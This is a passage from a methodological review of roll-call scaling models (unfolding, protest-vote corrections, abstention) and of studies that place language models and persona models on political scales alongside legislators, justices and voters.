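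Most votes split left from right, and the unfolding model can fit these by putting the curve's peak beyond the last voter, so that all the voters fall on one side of it. In a working-paper version of the article, Duck-Mayr and Montgomery simulated 400 votes by 100 people who followed the standard model. The unfolding model's positions correlated at 0.997 with the standard model's, so using it when it isn't needed does little harm.

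They also fitted it to 472 House votes from the first half of 2019. It put Ocasio-Cortez and her allies Ilhan Omar, Ayanna Pressley and Rashida Tlaib, together known as "the Squad", at the far left. It classified 95.3% of all votes correctly, compared with 95.2% for one-dimensional NOMINATE. For the Squad's votes on the final passage of bills, it classified 95.5% correctly, compared with 88.8% for NOMINATE. Checking only the overall fit would not have shown that NOMINATE had misplaced anyone.

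Unfolding can also recover information that the standard model discards. In a 2015 case about a Maryland tax, the Supreme Court's majority ruled that the tax discriminated against interstate commerce. Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas dissented because they rejected the doctrine behind the ruling. Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Elena Kagan also dissented, but they accepted the doctrine and thought the majority applied it too strictly. The standard model extracts no information about ideology from this case, while the unfolding model uses it as evidence that the majority was in the middle. In about a quarter of the divided cases that Duck-Mayr and Montgomery studied, the dissenters or the majority came from both ends of the Court.

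The main drawback is that the model is hard to compute. A no vote could come from either end of the scale, so very different sets of positions can fit the votes almost equally well, and ordinary programs get stuck on one of them. To avoid this, Duck-Mayr and Montgomery ran six linked searches, some of which moved more freely than others, and let them exchange their current estimates.

A newer version, the probit unfolding model, is easier to connect to the theory of voting. It gives each bill three positions, a yea at ψ₂ and a nay on each side of it, at ψ₁ and ψ₃. A legislator votes yea only if she prefers ψ₂ to both of the others. With squared distances, as in the standard model:

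P(yea) = P(e₁ < β₁(θ − c₁) and e₂ < β₂(θ − c₂))

c₁ = (ψ₁ + ψ₂)/2 and c₂ = (ψ₂ + ψ₃)/2

β₁ = 2(ψ₂ − ψ₁) and β₂ = 2(ψ₂ − ψ₃)

The model now has two cutpoints, c₁ and c₂, and β₁ and β₂ have opposite signs. The random terms e₁ and e₂ are normally distributed with a correlation of one half, because both comparisons include the error in how much she likes the yea option.

If some legislators hold out for 22 dollars on the bill to raise the minimum wage from 10 to 14, the cutpoints are 12 and 18 dollars. When e₁ and e₂ each have a standard deviation of 20, as in the earlier example, a legislator who wants 15 dollars has an 88% chance of voting yea, almost the same as before. The chance is about 5% for one who wants 20 dollars and nearly zero for one who wants 25, whereas the standard model would have both voting yea almost every time. If the analyst moves ψ₃ infinitely far away, nobody holds out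 for it and the formula reduces to the standard one.

In House votes from 1987 to 2022 (the 100th to 117th Congresses), the probit unfolding model fitted better than the standard Bayesian model in every Congress, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. It also fitted better than the older unfolding model in all but the 110th to 112th Congresses, where it fitted slightly worse. In the 107th House, where the results of the two unfolding models differed most, the probit version placed several members of centrist Democratic groups closer to the centre, which fits their reputations better. But it needs a lot of computing, with runs of 400,000 steps compared with 30,000 for the standard model. Both unfolding models sometimes place a centrist at an extreme, because they allow a no vote to come from either end of the scale.

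Duck-Mayr and Montgomery checked whether Ocasio-Cortez and the Republicans had some underlying agreement that a second dimension would show. They found almost no sign of one in the cases they examined. In their data, two-dimensional NOMINATE also fitted the Squad's votes less well than the one-dimensional unfolding model did.

### Giving protest votes their own term

Two members can be equally left-wing but differ in how often they cast protest votes. Ocasio-Cortez and Barbara Lee both have very liberal records, but only Ocasio-Cortez has cast many. An unfolding model can't represent this difference because it gives everyone at the same position the same probability of voting yes on a given bill.

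Seo and colleagues instead use a term, γ, to set aside individual votes. Their program compares each vote with the one predicted from the legislator's estimated position. If the gap exceeds a set threshold, γ accounts for it and the vote no longer affects the estimate. In a simulation with 1,455 bills, they reversed 80 votes by each of four very left-wing Democrats. The standard method placed these four more than 0.6 units too far to the right, while the new method placed them within 0.2 units of their true positions. With real votes from the 116th House, the new method moved Ocasio-Cortez from the 48th percentile, counting from the left, to the 3rd.

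The program detects only whether a vote is surprising, not why it was cast, so it can't distinguish a protest from a real departure. It detected nine of the 13 likely protest votes by the Squad that Voteview had listed. It missed the other four because enough other members had also voted unexpectedly that the Squad's votes did not stand out. It might also assign a separate γ to a left-wing Democrat's votes on guns if she sincerely opposed gun control.

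The method moved Thomas Massie, a libertarian Republican, from the 76th percentile to the 99th, but many of the votes it discounted may have been sincere. He opposes spending bills so often that his nickname is "Mr. No."

Fowler and Lewis (2026), in *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress*, use a narrower definition. In their model, a vote can be a protest only if a member of the majority party votes nay when at least 90% of the party votes yea. Each member has a probability ρ (rho) of protesting on such occasions. If p is the probability of a yea given the member's position, Bayes' rule gives:

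P(protest given nay) = ρ/(ρ + (1 − ρ)(1 − p))

Suppose ρ is 5%. If a member's other votes imply a 99% chance of a yea, her nay has an 84% chance of being a protest. That chance falls to 8% if her other votes imply a 40% chance of a yea. The program gives likely protests less weight, re-estimates the positions, and repeats until the estimates converge.

Jared Golden was the only Democrat to vote against a bill expanding background checks for gun buyers. His other votes were also those of a very moderate Democrat, so the model treats this one as sincere. In the 117th Congress, the standard model ranked the six members of the enlarged Squad between 56th and 187th most liberal in the House, while the adjusted ranking puts them in six of the top seven places.

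Protests make up only about 1% to 3% of votes, according to UChicago News' *Roll-call votes may understate polarization in Congress, study finds*. Fowler and Lewis's results hardly change when they set the threshold anywhere from 70% to 95% instead of 90%. Adding ordinary dimensions to the standard model did not bring its main dimension any closer to their adjusted scores. But their model would still misplace a left-wing member with one sincere conservative conviction. The best evidence of such a conviction would be a pattern in the member's votes on that issue, since a real conviction about guns should affect most votes on guns, while a protest depends more on what the party's leaders are trying to pass.

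A persona model could plausibly produce the same pattern. A persona of a committed socialist might say no to a small rise in the minimum wage because it's too small. This is an inference, but a researcher could easily test it by asking again about a larger rise, which isn't possible in Congress. If the answer changes to yes, the persona was objecting from the left.

The target's own score can also be misplaced. A persona of Ocasio-Cortez that voted for every bill she thought better than nothing would be placed at the far left, well away from her NOMINATE score. A researcher should check whether that gap remains after one of these corrections before calling the persona unfaithful.

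### Strict party discipline

In many parliaments, members nearly always vote as their party tells them to, so their votes show little beyond which party they belong to. If 200 members of a party have identical voting records, any scaling method has to give all 200 the same position, however much they disagree in private.

*UK OC OK?* (Spirling and McLean 2007) shows that optimal classification puts members of the modern British House of Commons in a misleading order. The paper attributes this to the contest between government and opposition, in which the opposition votes strategically against nearly everything the government proposes, while government rebels vote against policies they really dislike.

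Suppose a Labour government proposes ten bills. Labour loyalists vote for all ten, Conservatives vote against all ten, and a group of left-wing Labour members votes against three that it finds too timid. The correct order is left-wingers, loyalists, Conservatives, but an ideal point program that uses this order can't fit the votes on those three bills without errors. It can fit every vote if it puts the left-wingers between the loyalists and the Conservatives, so it picks that incorrect order instead.

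In *Analyzing Roll Calls with Perfect Spatial Voting*, Rosenthal and Voeten (2004) appear to reach the opposite conclusion about optimal classification. They prefer it to models such as NOMINATE because strict discipline and strategic voting violate those models' assumptions about voters' errors. They studied France between 1946 and 1958, when a two-dimensional map could classify more than 95% of votes correctly in most sessions.

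The two findings are compatible because optimal classification still assumes that each member votes for the closer of two policies, and the British study shows what happens when members don't vote that way.

PoliticsHome describes a survey that ranked British members of Parliament from left to right using respondents' judgements instead of votes. Such rankings can separate members with identical voting records, but they measure reputations. Respondents seem to have placed one member too far left because they compared her with right-wing Conservatives in nearby seats. They also seem to have assumed that ethnic minority members were further left than they are.

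Party discipline would make some persona models look better than they are. A persona of a Labour member could match the member's voting record almost perfectly by following the party line, without representing anything about the individual. The party label in a prompt might even lead the persona to answer every question as a typical member would. This is an inference, though it fits the finding that simulated people are more consistent than real ones. Researchers could check it by removing the label and counting how many answers change.

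### Votes that never happen

A legislator's record leaves out the divisive bills that party leaders keep off the floor and the many questions settled by voice vote, which doesn't record who was on which side. Both omissions affect members' estimated positions on the scale.

A hundred party-line votes with a cutpoint of zero and a discrimination of 4 locate a Democrat at −1 with a standard error of 0.19. For a Democrat at −2, the standard error is about 1.4, because members that far left almost never vote against their party. A single vote with a cutpoint of −1.5 would provide more information about her than 300 party-line votes. Voteview partly explains Ocasio-Cortez's score this way. Early in the 116th Congress, few votes divided the left wing of her party from its moderates, so little in her record could offset her protest votes.

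Votes that members request can be just as unrepresentative. Any House member can demand a recorded vote on approving the Journal, the summary of the previous day's business. The House held 472 of these votes between 1991 and 2016, and none failed. Ocasio-Cortez voted against approving the Journal once in the 116th Congress, and NOMINATE gave that vote a probability of 6%. That vote is therefore one of the 24 that made her look moderate, although it had no policy content.

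The remedy is to ask everyone the same questions, including ones that party leaders would rather avoid. The candidate questionnaire that Shor and McCarty used to compare state legislatures does this, but candidates can decline to fill it in, and their answers are promises rather than votes.

With persona models, the researcher chooses the questions. If every question divides the typical left-winger from the typical right-winger, a persona of a radical and a persona of a mainstream party supporter on the same side will give the same answers. Telling them apart requires questions that divide people within each camp. This effect doesn't need to be tested separately for personas, because it depends on the questions and not on who answers them.

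### A changing agenda

Comparisons over time are harder still, because Congress votes on different bills every year. DW-NOMINATE, the version of NOMINATE most often used for this purpose, links the years through members who serve in several Congresses. It lets each member's position move only in a straight line over a career. If the agenda shifts towards issues that divide the parties more sharply, members can appear to move apart even if nobody has changed their mind.

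Moskowitz, Rogowski and Snyder (2022), in *Parsing Party Polarization in Congress*, tested this with the same candidate questionnaire, whose core questions did not change from 1996 to 2008. In DW-NOMINATE scores, about half of the recent growth in polarization came from sitting members becoming more extreme, and the other half from new members replacing more moderate ones. On the fixed questions, legislators' positions stayed consistent over their time in office, and replacement, almost entirely among Republicans, explained virtually all of the growth. Most of the growth was on social issues.

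The polarization was therefore real, but individual members only appeared to move. This matters for a persona model of one legislator, because a target who seems to have drifted right over ten years may simply have faced different bills.

Holding the questions fixed limited the sample to the members who had answered the questionnaire at least twice, about 28% of those who served in this period. Moskowitz and colleagues found that polarization in these members' roll-call votes grew almost exactly as much as in the whole House, which is reassuring, but they could not check whether the members who didn't respond had changed their views more.

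Persona studies could run into the same problem if they compare a model's answers to new questions with a target's answers from years ago. A language model may also answer an old question in light of later events. If asked as a voter from 2008 whether health spending should rise, it might draw on debates about laws passed later. The answers could then differ even if nobody's values had changed. This is again an inference, and researchers could check it by stating the date and the policies then in force.

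### Abstention

Standard methods treat a missing vote as if the member had been absent for reasons unrelated to the bill, but some absences are deliberate.

In May 2021 the House passed a bill to fund security at the Capitol by 213 votes to 212. All six members of the Squad objected to spending more on police. Cori Bush, Omar and Pressley voted no. Jamaal Bowman, Ocasio-Cortez and Tlaib voted "present", which counts for neither side. If those three had also voted no, the bill would have failed. Although all six shared an objection, a standard analysis counts the three who voted no as having sided with the Republicans and ignores the three "present" votes.

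Members can also avoid votes that would reveal their moderation. Suppose a moderate Democrat disagrees with the party on 10 of 100 party-line votes, each with a discrimination of 4 and a cutpoint of zero. If the member votes on all 100, the estimated position is −0.55. If the member skips six of the ten where they disagree, the estimate moves to −0.78, making the member look more loyal only because those disagreements are missing from the record.

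An analyst can treat a deliberate abstention as a separate answer. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery did something similar for the Supreme Court, where justices who agree with a result may write separately to give different reasons. When they treated these opinions as a third answer, the average uncertainty about the justices' positions fell from 0.215 to 0.189, partly because they could then use 276 cases instead of 203. But the extra answer needs extra parameters, and in a legislature the analyst has to work out which absences were deliberate. A vote of "present" is clearly deliberate, but a legislator who is absent may be ill.

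Language models abstain too, by refusing to answer or by saying "it depends", as many did in Mahajan and colleagues' experiments. If a persona does this mainly on divisive questions such as abortion, treating the answers as missing removes some of the items that would best show where it stands. A model may also refuse more often when its persona holds extreme views, and the refusals would then hide that extremism, much as the Democrat's absences hid moderation. Reporting how often the persona and its target each decline to answer, item by item, would reveal either problem.

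### Items on which nearly everyone agrees

An analyst could learn a lot about the five dissenters from a vote of 430 to 5, but five are too few to estimate the item's cutpoint and discrimination with any precision. W-NOMINATE's 2.5% cut-off for lopsided votes is also the default in *Optimal Classification Roll Call Scaling*, the usual software for optimal classification. Seo and colleagues exclude votes with 1% or less on the losing side.

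In a House of 435 members, the 2.5% rule removes every vote with ten or fewer dissenters. This biases the results against small groups at the extremes. If the four original members of the Squad oppose a bill that everybody else supports, the program discards the vote, although it could help show that they are at one end of the scale. If they oppose a bill alongside 190 Republicans, the program keeps the vote and moves them towards the centre.

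Lowering the threshold recovers the lost information, but it also gives more influence to accidents and isolated protests. A method that can discount individual votes reduces that risk. In a survey, a better solution is to replace questions that nearly everyone answers the same way with more demanding ones. Almost everyone agrees that the government should help disaster victims, for example, but they may disagree about a tax to pay for it.

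A persona model may carelessly misread a negative and reject something that 99% of people support. That answer probably reveals nothing about its values, but if the item has high discrimination, it can shift the persona's estimated position considerably, as a single protest vote does for a legislator. How often this happens is an open question. Asking the same question in two wordings, one of them reversed, would catch many of these mistakes.

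## Experiments that place language models among legislators, judges and voters

Several teams have placed language models on political scales alongside real people. Their prompts give the model no role, or only a general one such as "a U.S. voter", so the experiments can't measure fidelity to a particular target's values. They do show how scaling methods handle non-human respondents, and which default tendencies a persona prompt would have to overcome.

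### Forty-three models on three scales

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest of these experiments in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. For the current version of the paper, they asked 43 models in the spring of 2026 to vote on bills, decide court cases and answer survey questions, then compared the responses with those of people who had faced the same items.

For Congress, the researchers used 1,221 floor votes since 2007 and the records of 1,327 members. They prompted each model to pretend to be a member of the House and choose yea, nay or abstain. They left out procedural and committee votes because it is hard to give a model enough context for them. On the main axis of a two-dimensional W-NOMINATE map, the models spanned most of the gap between the parties and fell to the left of the typical Republican.

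Aldahoul and colleagues also interpret the second axis as civil rights and conclude that the models are very liberal on it. But they contradict themselves in describing the axis. They say that its upper end is conservative and that most models are "well above the Republican distribution", which would make the models very conservative, but in the same sentence they put the models on the liberal side of the Democratic median. The civil rights label is also doubtful for votes since 2007, because the second dimension mattered most between about 1939 and 1970. It is safer to draw no conclusion from this axis.

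For the Supreme Court, the researchers used 1,749 cases from 2006 to 2026 and a one-dimensional Bayesian model, with Antonin Scalia fixed on the right and Ruth Bader Ginsburg on the left. Every language model they plotted was to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy. Some were near the centre, and a few small models were further left than Ketanji Brown Jackson.

This scale may partly describe how language models differ from each other, because the researchers estimated the positions of 40 language models and only 16 justices together. For 305 of the cases there were no recorded votes by individual justices, so the language models alone determined those items' parameters. This might explain why the scale puts Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett closer to the centre than Kennedy, although most observers consider both more conservative than he was. Their placement could also be due to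 their joining the Court later and hearing different cases. Estimating the items' parameters from the justices' votes alone would remove the language models' influence on the scale.

The voter scale doesn't have this problem, because 60,000 people and only 41 models answered its questions. The researchers took 46 questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, and used principal components analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the answers that captures the most variation, here 32%. Strong Republicans averaged about 4.2 and strong Democrats about −3. Every language model had a negative score. GPT-4o was well to the left of the average strong Democrat. The most conservative models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Phi 3.5 MoE, were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

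### Moderate beside legislators, liberal beside voters

The same models therefore look moderate in Congress and strongly liberal among voters. One reason is that legislators are much more loyal to their side than voters are. Aldahoul and colleagues coded each answer as +1 or −1 and calculated the variance. If a respondent takes one side with probability p, then:

variance = 4p(1 − p)

When votes in Congress were coded by whether members sided with their own party's majority, the median member's variance was 0.19, which corresponds to voting with the party about 95% of the time. Survey answers were coded by whether they were conservative, and strong partisans had an average variance of 0.61, which corresponds to giving about 81% of answers on one side. A model that takes the liberal side 80% of the time would look like a typical strong Democrat among voters but an unusually disloyal Democrat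 in Congress.

Models also seem to have trouble telling the liberal side of a bill or case from the conservative one. Aldahoul and colleagues say that the text rarely makes it obvious which side is conservative, so the models' votes "scatter". They measured how often each model sided with Republicans rather than Democrats. On court cases, the median variance was 0.99, which corresponds to a nearly even split of about 55 to 45.

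The evidence of scattering is weaker for bills. The researchers describe the models as split about evenly on bills too, but the median variance was 0.66, which corresponds to a 79 to 21 split. The average variance on the survey was similar, at 0.60. The researchers' coding rule is also ambiguous when most Democrats and most Republicans voted the same way, so we can't infer from the 79% how partisan the models were.

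### Positions on single issues

Aldahoul and colleagues argue that the models appear moderate on average because their strongly partisan positions cancel out. To show this, they scaled each issue separately, setting the average strong Democrat to 0 and the average strong Republican to 1. The table gives some of the results for the 2022 survey.

| | Abortion | Police | Guns | Climate | Immigration | Healthcare |
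|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median voter | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | −0.34 | −0.52 | −0.02 | −0.26 | 0.00 | −0.21 |
| Mistral Large | −0.34 | 0.84 | 0.06 | −0.26 | −0.46 | −0.21 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.70 | 0.44 | 1.05 | 0.37 | 0.50 | −0.21 |
| Grok 4 | −0.34 | −0.18 | 1.05 | −0.02 | 0.50 | −0.21 |

Some models combine left-wing and right-wing positions. Mistral Large, for example, is to the left of strong Democrats on immigration and abortion but close to strong Republicans on the police. Most models, however, are liberal on most issues. Across the 2022 survey and a second one from 2024, about half of all the models' positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

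It is also easier than it sounds for a model to score as "more liberal than the average strong Democrat." Some strong Democrats occasionally give conservative answers, so anyone who gives the liberal answer to every question falls to the left of their average. On healthcare, 32 of the 39 models in the full table have the same score, −0.21, presumably because they gave the same answers to a handful of questions.

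Each issue had only four to eight questions in 2022, so a few answers can greatly change a model's estimated position. Claude 4.6 Sonnet's position on guns was nearly the same on the 2022 questions (1.05) as on the 2024 ones (0.99, in a category that also included the police). Its position on abortion fell from 0.70 to −0.21, while the median voter's fell only from 0.26 to 0.17. The same version of the model answered both surveys, so the change must come from the questions or the scaling.

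### Wording and answer order

To test whether the prompt was producing these results, Aldahoul and colleagues rewrote it in five ways and measured agreement with the original answers using Cohen's κ (kappa), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Three versions reworded the request to answer as a voter, and their average κ was 0.77. The version without the instruction to pretend had a κ of 0.72, and the version that asked the model to answer "as an LLM" had a κ of 0.62.

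Their conclusion that the exact wording makes essentially no difference is too strong. For a model that supports about half the proposals, a κ of 0.7 means that roughly 15% of its answers change. The averages also cover only the 33 models that took a side on at least half the questions under every prompt, and they fall to 0.67, 0.62 and 0.53 when the other models are included. Models also varied a lot, with an average κ for the three reworded voter prompts of 0.96 for GPT-4o and 0.52 for Falcon 3. The researchers tested these rewordings only on the survey questions, so we don't know how much the wording affected the votes on bills and cases.

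An earlier test of 31 models shuffled the order of the possible answers, and most models' answers stayed largely the same. The clearest exception was Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model. Its answers matched across orderings no more often than chance on the 2022 survey questions, only a little more often than chance on the 2024 ones, and slightly less often than chance on bills. In the current study, Llama 3.2 1B is one of the most liberal models when placed in Congress, but its position may reflect the order of the options more than the content of the bills.

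Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, varied the wording more widely. They gave 11 older models 89 political statements, each in 30 versions, and let them answer freely. A classifier sorted the answers into agreement, disagreement and neutrality. Some versions reversed the statement's politics, so that "it is good to have a strong leader who ignores parliament" became support for a leader who works with parliament. The measures of political lean were often unstable across versions. Some models, including GPT-3.5, also looked more biased on the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, than on statements from the World Values Survey.

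### Where the liberal lean comes from

Companies usually build a chatbot by training a base model to predict text, then training it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Faulborn and colleagues found that models were generally further left after this second stage, called instruction tuning.

Aldahoul and colleagues found the same with newer models. They gave the survey questions to the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models, five times in each of two answer orders, and placed them on a scale estimated from human answers alone. On the 2022 questions, the instruction-tuned version was to the left of the base version by 3.4 points for Qwen 2.5 7B, 2.9 points for Falcon 3 and 1.0 point for Llama 3.1 70B. The average strong Democrat and the average strong Republican are about seven points apart on their main scale for that survey. All three instruction-tuned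 versions were close to the average strong Democrat.

They had to exclude a fourth model, the base version of Mistral Nemo, because it always chose whichever answer came first. It supported every proposal when the answers were in one order and opposed every proposal when they were reversed. Using only one order would still have produced a position for the model.

This affects persona models because most of them are instruction-tuned chatbots with a persona prompt on top. If the prompt only partly overrides the model's usual answers, the persona will tend to drift towards the position of a strong Democrat. Placing the default model on the same scale as the persona and its target would help show whether the persona's errors are in the direction of the default model.

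### A questionnaire and 48 referenda

In Barmettler's Swiss study, models sided with the left on a questionnaire but mostly with the centre on referenda. The questionnaire came from Smartvote, a website that matches Swiss voters with candidates. It has 75 questions about policy proposals, and 184 elected members of the National Council had answered it. Barmettler estimated the axes from the politicians' answers alone and then placed 66 models on them. All 66 were in a narrow region on the centre-left. Agreement was 92.3% among the leading models and 88.6% among politicians from the same party.

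Barmettler then gave nine models the official summaries of 48 federal referenda held between 2021 and 2026. One refused nearly every question, which left eight. For each model, Barmettler correlated the parties' order from left to right with how much the model agreed with them. The average correlation was −0.77 on the questionnaire and 0.34 on the referenda, so on average the models agreed more with parties on the left in the questionnaire and more with parties on the right in the referenda. The correlation between a model's questionnaire position and its direction on the referenda was −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance (p = 0.55).

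The two instruments also used different scales. Smartvote has four answers (yes, rather yes, rather no and no), and Barmettler scored agreement on it by the squared distance between answers. The referenda allowed only yes or no. This difference could in principle reverse the order of the parties, although Barmettler argues that it could only lower the level of agreement. Suppose a model answers "rather yes" to three questions. A left-wing party answers "rather yes", "rather no" and "rather no", and a centre party answers "rather yes", "rather yes" and "no". On the four-point scale, the model agrees more with the left-wing party, by 83% to 81%. If the answers are reduced to yes or no, it agrees more with the centre party, by 67% to 33%.

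This may not be the whole explanation, but it is worth checking because the models' answers to the questionnaire favoured the Social Democrats over the centre party Die Mitte by only four points. On the referenda, their answers favoured Die Mitte by 22 points. Converting the questionnaire answers to yes or no and repeating the comparison would show how much the scale contributed.

Barmettler favours the explanation that models support change in the abstract but reject it once a proposal has concrete drawbacks. This fits Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large, which voted no 94% and 83% of the time, whichever side had proposed the change. But the other six models voted yes 45% to 65% of the time, so a general reluctance to change things can't explain why most of them also moved to the centre.

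The models may have memorised the referendum results. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority in 47 of the 48 referenda, and a model that reproduced the outcomes from memory would look centrist if the centre parties usually won. Barmettler compared referenda held before and after each model's release and found no significant drop in agreement with the outcome. For two of the models, however, only eight referenda came after release, and both models agreed with the outcome somewhat less often on those.

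Some models' answers changed with the language of the question. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98% of the referenda, while Llama 4 Maverick did so on 58% and Mistral on 50%. Llama voted yes on 65% of the proposals in German and 94% in Italian. These changes didn't match the real differences between German-speaking and French-speaking voters. If a persona study translates its questionnaire for one of these models, an effect of the language could look like a difference in values.

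### Motions in three parliaments

Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, used far more items. They asked models to vote for or against 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish. The models, which included Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, were small or old by current standards. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with right-wing ones.

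Chen and colleagues estimated ideal points from votes together with ratings from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate parties on economics and on social values. They trained a regression to predict each party's ratings from its votes, then applied it to the language models. When they left out one party at a time, the votes still accounted for 81% to 97% of the variation in the ratings. As with fixed calibration, adding more language models wouldn't change the axes.

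The method also gives the axes clear meanings, but one Dutch result is odd. The models agreed most with parties such as GroenLinks-PvdA and the animal rights party PvdD, which score between 1 and 2 on the social axis, where lower scores are more progressive. Yet the regression placed the models at 5 to 6, close to moderate Christian parties.

Random errors could produce this. In a linear regression, a model that votes like a party at position P but flips each vote with probability f will be placed, on average, at:

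(1 − 2f)P + 2fC

Here C is the position of a model that votes by flipping a coin. Suppose C is 5.5 and the party is at 1.5. A model that reverses 30% of the party's votes would score 3.9, and one that reverses 40% would score 4.7. The second model still agrees with the party on 60% of votes, but it looks like a social moderate. Testing the regression on parties would not reveal this problem, because parties vote much more consistently.

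Chen and colleagues also tested prompts that name the party behind a motion. Most models became less likely to support a motion when the prompt attributed it to a right-wing party, and this effect was strong for GPT-4o mini in all three countries. Llama 2 7B often became more likely to support a motion whichever party the prompt named. Researchers measuring a persona's position on a policy should therefore leave party names out of the prompt, unless the target saw them too.

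### Refusing to answer

In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) argue that many default models avoid politics rather than lean to one side. They wrote 105 statements on economic and social policy and collected free-text responses from ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama 3.2 1B. They also fine-tuned a liberal and a conservative version of each model. Another language model sorted the responses into four levels of agreement, plus a category for declining to answer.

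They analysed the responses in two stages. The first is an ordinary two-parameter IRT model, except that the "yes" is a refusal:

P(refusal) = logistic(α(θ − β))

In this stage, θ measures how readily a model refuses, and β is higher for statements that fewer models refuse. The second stage estimates each model's left-right position using only the statements it answered. It uses an ordinal model, in which the gap between "agree" and "strongly agree" can vary between statements.

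The default ChatGPT 3.5 refused 92.6% of the time and the default Llama 3.2 1B refused 55.0%. After partisan fine-tuning, both ChatGPT versions refused less than 2% of the time, and the two Llama versions refused 3.5% and 12.6%. Each default model was between its liberal and conservative versions on the left-right scale.

Separating refusal from political lean avoids treating evasion as moderation, but ChatGPT's placement is fragile because it refused 92.6% of the time. That leaves about eight statements per run, which may be the least controversial ones. The scale also depends on only six models, each of which responded 105 times. Repeating the questions measures these six precisely but reveals little about how the statements would work for other models. No people answered the statements, so "between the liberal and conservative versions" only means between two chatbots that the researchers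 had trained to disagree.

Newer models can also have high refusal rates. In Barmettler's study, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the referenda when given the short German summary, but only 13% when given the full text. Grok 4.20 refused more often when given more text. In Aldahoul and colleagues' survey, GLM 5 Turbo has some of the most extreme scores, from −1.23 on government spending to 1.92 on immigration. But it took a side under both the original and the reworded voter prompts on only 19% of the questions, so its scores deserve little weight.

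### Does a model have a stable position?

Aldahoul and colleagues doubt that a language model has a single ideology to estimate. They think it has a set of possible response patterns and that the prompt selects one. The opposing view is that prompts may shift all the models, but some remain reliably to the left of others, much as some students reliably do better than others on both easy and hard exams.

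Good evidence supports the second view as long as the items stay the same. Most models in Aldahoul and colleagues' study gave similar answers to differently worded prompts. Chen and colleagues found that rewording their prompt changed some votes, especially those of small models, but hardly affected which parties the models resembled. Barmettler cites earlier research in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in political positions and the phrasing explained less than 2%.

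The order of the models often changes when the items change. Phi 3.5 MoE was among the most liberal models when placed in Congress but among the three most conservative on the voter survey. In the Swiss study, answers to the questionnaire did not reliably predict answers on the referenda. The general lean to the left on policy questions does seem to carry over, since it appears in American surveys, the Swiss questionnaire and the motions of three parliaments.

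Aldahoul and colleagues also looked for this lean in ordinary conversation. They took 1,019 real political conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, put each user's question to five newer models, and had three other language models label the answers liberal, conservative or neutral. For every model, liberal answers outnumbered conservative ones, by 7 to 24 percentage points. Most answers were neutral, though, and the labeling models often disagreed (average κ = 0.38), so the ranking of the five models is uncertain.

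A separate experiment suggests that a model's survey position may not matter much when people simply chat with it. In the experiment, 1,523 people had three-minute discussions about policy proposals with models that the survey had placed at the liberal or conservative end of an issue. When the models had no instruction to take a side, people's opinions didn't move towards the model's survey position. When the prompt told the model to argue for one side, the effect was about 10.6 points larger. The models may have rarely expressed their survey positions in conversation, or they may have expressed them without persuading anyone.

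A persona model and its target need to answer the same items, in the same language and with the same possible answers. Predicting how a persona would vote on bills requires testing it on bills.

### Moderate or merely inconsistent?

A model in the middle of a scale may hold moderate positions, or its answers may have no political pattern. Aldahoul and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by measuring inconsistency as the variance of each model's survey answers. They concluded that the models are about as consistent as strongly partisan voters.

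The variance can't show this, because 4p(1 − p) depends only on the share of conservative answers. Suppose three people each give 23 conservative answers to the 46 questions. One is a real moderate who accepts mild conservative proposals and rejects strong ones. Another is firmly right-wing on half the issues and firmly left-wing on the rest. The third flips a coin for each answer. All three have a variance of 1, the highest possible, so by this measure the moderate is completely inconsistent.

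The same problem affects their finding that instruction tuning makes models more coherent. Qwen 2.5 gave conservative answers 46% of the time before tuning and 20% afterwards. That change alone reduces the variance from about 1 to 0.63, so the lower variance is just another measure of the shift to the left. Their second measure uses the standard error of each ideal point, but in a two-parameter IRT model with complete answers, that error depends on the estimated position and not on whether the answers are consistent with one another.

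Faulborn and colleagues' score has a similar limitation. It subtracts a model's lean on left-wing statements from its lean on right-wing ones, so a model that agrees with everything gets zero, just like one that is neutral about everything. They intended this, since they don't consider a model biased if it argues for both sides. But it's hard to predict from a score of zero how the model will answer the next question.

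The Swiss referenda show that a central position can be misleading. Of the 40 with a clear political direction, Grok took the progressive side in 45% and Mistral in half, because both voted no on most proposals. Someone could predict most of their votes from that tendency, but not from the label "centrist" alone.

Base models are harder to judge. Qwen 2.5 looks centrist before instruction tuning, and its answers were not simply random, since more than 85% of its most common answers stayed the same when the researchers reversed the answer order. But stable answers can still have no consistent political basis if, for example, a model reacts to particular words in the question.

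Person fit could help settle the matter, and Aldahoul and colleagues already have the data to calculate it. They could estimate the item parameters from the 60,000 human respondents, then compare each model's fit with that of people at the same position. A model with no political pattern would fit much worse than most of those people. The comparison would work best for models near the centre of the human range. Few of the instruction-tuned models fall there on this survey, but a persona model of a moderate voter should.

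## Persona models compared with the people and populations they imitate

When a persona model has a real target, researchers can check its answers against what the target said or did. Legislators are convenient targets because their votes are public and they all vote on the same bills. Survey respondents are more like the people researchers usually want to simulate, but they answer fewer political questions and are less consistent.

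### Simulating the European Parliament

Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, had four language models impersonate 710 members of the Parliament on 47 important votes from 2024. The prompt gave either a summary of the member's Wikipedia page or the member's name, gender, age, birthplace, country, national party and European group (an alliance of national parties). To describe each proposal, the prompt included the speeches that the groups' representatives had made about it, with names and parties removed. The model then voted for the proposal, voted against it or abstained.

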